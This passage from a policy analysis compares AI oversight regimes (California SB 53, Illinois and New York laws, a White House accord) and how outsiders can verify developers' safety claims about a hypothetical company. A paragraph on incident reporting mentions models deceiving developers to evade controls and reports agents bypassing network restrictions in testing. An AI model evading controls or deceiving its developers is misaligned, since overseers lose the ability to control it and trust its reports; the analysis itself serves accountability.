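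SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Calder's claim that "our safety committee can stop any release" is arguably such a statement, because the charter leaves out updates and internal use. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but Calder's own charter would undermine that defence. A $1 million penalty would not deter a company that expected to gain $50 million from the claim, even if it were certain to be caught, so deterrence would have to come mostly from the threat of lawsuits by investors and customers.

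Much of what California collects is public. Developers publish their frameworks and a report with each new model, and they publish a justification for any material change to a framework within 30 days of making it. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator can compare the public version with the original, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

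Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. All covered developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents that count involve actual harm to people. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions during training and testing, but it is debatable whether this met the definition. The EU's code is clearer because it asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

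The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who just enters the release command may not qualify. It protects them when they disclose information to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, so this provision would not have protected Tomek Korbak for what he told METR.

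Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter. This would give Calder's board information that managers do not select, which OpenAI's directors felt they lacked in 2023.

### The audit that California dropped

SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check whether the framework is accurate. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required such a check, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

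SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted material and written a report identifying any breaches. The report would also have assessed the company's internal controls, including whether it had designated senior people to ensure compliance and given them enough power to do it. This last check is very close to the question about Calder's committee. The developer would have published a redacted copy of the report and given the attorney general the full version on request.

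Seth and Sankarapu describe the change from SB 1047 to SB 53 as keeping the claims about catastrophic risk while removing the means of verification. They are right that California dropped the audits, but they also list civil penalties as dropped, and SB 53 includes them.

They rated how well the access that independent evaluators can get matches the access that each law assumes. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk received a middle rating, because special access arrangements could close the gap. SB 53 received the worst rating, because checking claims about catastrophic capabilities would take access to a model's internal workings that evaluators do not routinely have. Governance claims are easier to check. An auditor with an ordinary right to read minutes and question staff could check Calder's committee today, so California needs a legal duty for this purpose, but existing techniques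 are enough.

Illinois has now created such a duty through its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The act requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year and sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Developers must also publish and update a framework that covers internal governance. The coalition campaigns for such laws and commented on the bill's wording to Illinois lawmakers, so it is not a neutral judge of how well the law will work. The audit's value for checking a claim like Calder's will depend on whether auditors test the governance part of a framework by sampling decisions or only confirm that that part exists.

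Two other states are working on rules for who may be an auditor. Virginia has directed a legislative commission to recommend how to license independent auditors, and lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027. In California, SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone not listed from offering AI audits. A registry could help against the lenient auditors Keller Scholl expects, provided the state removes them from it.

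New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them and publish annual reports.

| Regime | Record required | Who sees it | Power to demand more | Maximum penalty |
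|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Technical documents, safety framework, a report on each model, incident reports | Mostly the AI Office | Binding requests and the office's own evaluations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports, internal-use summaries | The public sees the first two, and a state office receives the others | The attorney general can demand records in an investigation | $1 million per violation |
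| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety framework and incident reports | The public sees the framework, and a state office receives the reports | Oversight by the new office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | No fixed record | Each company's board | None | None |

### The White House accord

The last row refers to a single page that President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its text. Each company should adopt four "layers of controls and audits":

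1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

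The third layer is what auditors call a test of operating effectiveness, and SB 53 has no equivalent. The first layer also covers training, which Calder's charter does not mention. On paper, the accord addresses some important gaps in state law. But the board committee's task is to see that the company fixes problems, and the accord does not give it the power to stop a release, so Calder could satisfy the fourth layer with a committee that has no veto.

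Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it has no legal force. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, compares the accord with the legal requirement that agreements made by CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the article, written by a former CFIUS member, calls both words unfalsifiable. The accord uses "will" only for regular meetings about standards. It does end by describing the companies as "committed" to the controls and audits, which is a little firmer than the article acknowledges.

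Stan lists the dates the companies agreed to on 3 December. The dates make their promises easier to test, but outsiders will not be able to see most of the evidence.

| Deadline | Commitment | What would settle it | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A list of its members and whom they report to | Only if the company publishes it |
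| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The signed contract | Only if the company or auditor discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, and evidence that staff follow them | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether the company is keeping to the accord | The minutes | Only if the company reports the meeting |

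The last commitment is the weakest. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company that tried and failed would still have kept the commitment. Under the statement, the companies would also hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", whereas the accord asked for an assessment of the controls. These could be very different jobs, because only the assessment involves finding out who acted when the monitoring raised an alarm.

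National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists what the accord leaves open: who counts as independent, what qualifications auditors need, how they should test, whether anyone must publish the results, and what a board committee must do about a serious finding. The December dates did not settle these points and include no deadline for finishing an audit. The two deadlines are a month apart, but Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at their second assurance level to take months, so a committee that meets in January will probably have little or nothing from an auditor who started at the end of December.

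It is also unclear which committees would qualify. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's, and the accord does not address committees set up this way.

Calder could therefore keep its promises while giving outsiders little assurance. It could hire an auditor on 31 December and choose the firm that helped design its controls, the conflict of interest Desai warns about. It could limit the audit to two tests of one model, keep the report private and hold a short committee meeting in January. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly criticises the accord for letting companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

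Ordinary law can still reach a company that lies about what it has done. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, is investigating several leading AI companies and will probably compel executives to testify and hand over documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If Calder falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the FTC could treat the announcement as deceptive. Calder would be much safer saying nothing, since the accord does not require anyone to announce who the auditor is or what they found.

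The accord may be a first step toward legislation, since its text suggests that "it may make sense to codify" the four layers. In early October, the government's new Super Intelligence Force, which arranged the December dates, was given 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is due around the time of the companies' last deadline.

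### What low scores mean

The 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, giving credit only for what the companies had disclosed in public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

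A company that scores zero there may still protect its weights well. Companies with excellent security have good reasons not to publish the details, and companies with poor security have even stronger reasons. Suppose 70 of 100 companies protect their weights well, 14 of those publish enough to earn credit, and none of the other 30 do. Then 86 companies score zero, and 56 of them have good security. A zero would lower an outsider's confidence that a company has good security only from 70 to 65 per cent.

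A score of zero is much stronger evidence of a broken promise when the promise was to publish something. If a company promised to report on the capabilities and limits of each model and no report exists, it has broken that promise. The study's average combines promises to publish with other promises, so it is a better measure of how much companies disclose than of how they behave. The separate scores for each commitment are more useful than the average.

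Scores for safety frameworks have a different limitation, because they are based on what companies have written, and a company might do more or less than its framework requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the review that found board-level risk oversight at only three of twelve developers, graded the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The developers scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best practice from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent, so developers could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices.

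The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies more broadly in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. Independent experts judged them on 35 indicators, using public information and a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers grades in the D range. Companies could use the questionnaire to explain what they had not published, but their answers were self-reported.

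High scores can mislead as well. A method that rewards disclosure would give Calder points for publishing its committee's charter even if the committee were powerless. Scorers could make their results more informative by recording "not met", "not disclosed" and "unknown" separately, as a good record of authority does. Regulators with legal powers can find out which one applies, as the AI Office did in August when it asked more than 30 companies for their missing training summaries.

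### The government's unpublished framework

Officials who ask companies for records should meet similar standards themselves. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary framework under which the federal government would examine frontier models before their release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies in early August but kept the text private, which annoyed smaller AI companies.

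There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Crowell & Moring link the June order to concern about the newest models' cyberattack abilities. If the government published its exact tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers could learn which abilities officials consider most dangerous. These risks don't justify withholding the whole framework, because publishing details such as the length of a review or the title of the official who conducts it would help neither group.

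A coalition of 28 organisations made this distinction in a letter to the president on 9 September (ARI 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was one of the two lead signatories, and the coalition ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accepted that the government might withhold some portions of the framework for confidentiality or national security, but argued that it had to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation. They feared that officials could use early access to restrict what the public may use, and that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would help entrench those companies. They also wanted Congress to see the framework while drafting its own rules.

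The coalition first argues that a government reviewer that can delay a model has some of the power that Calder claims for its committee, so the public needs the same information about the reviewer: who decides, under which document, and who can overrule them. A company might agree to a "voluntary" delay because it fears losing federal contracts, or it might ignore the reviewers without consequence. Outsiders cannot judge which is more likely without the text. They also cannot tell whether a model that went through the review passed it.

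The framework was unpublished when the coalition wrote, and it is unconfirmed whether the government has released it since. Under the labels from the two worked examples, its contents were "undisclosed" on 9 September, and the entry is due for another check. The government could reduce the secrecy without revealing any tests by publishing the framework's procedures and letting the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, read the rest in confidence. It could also publish a hash of the full text now, so that anyone could check whether a version released later had been changed.
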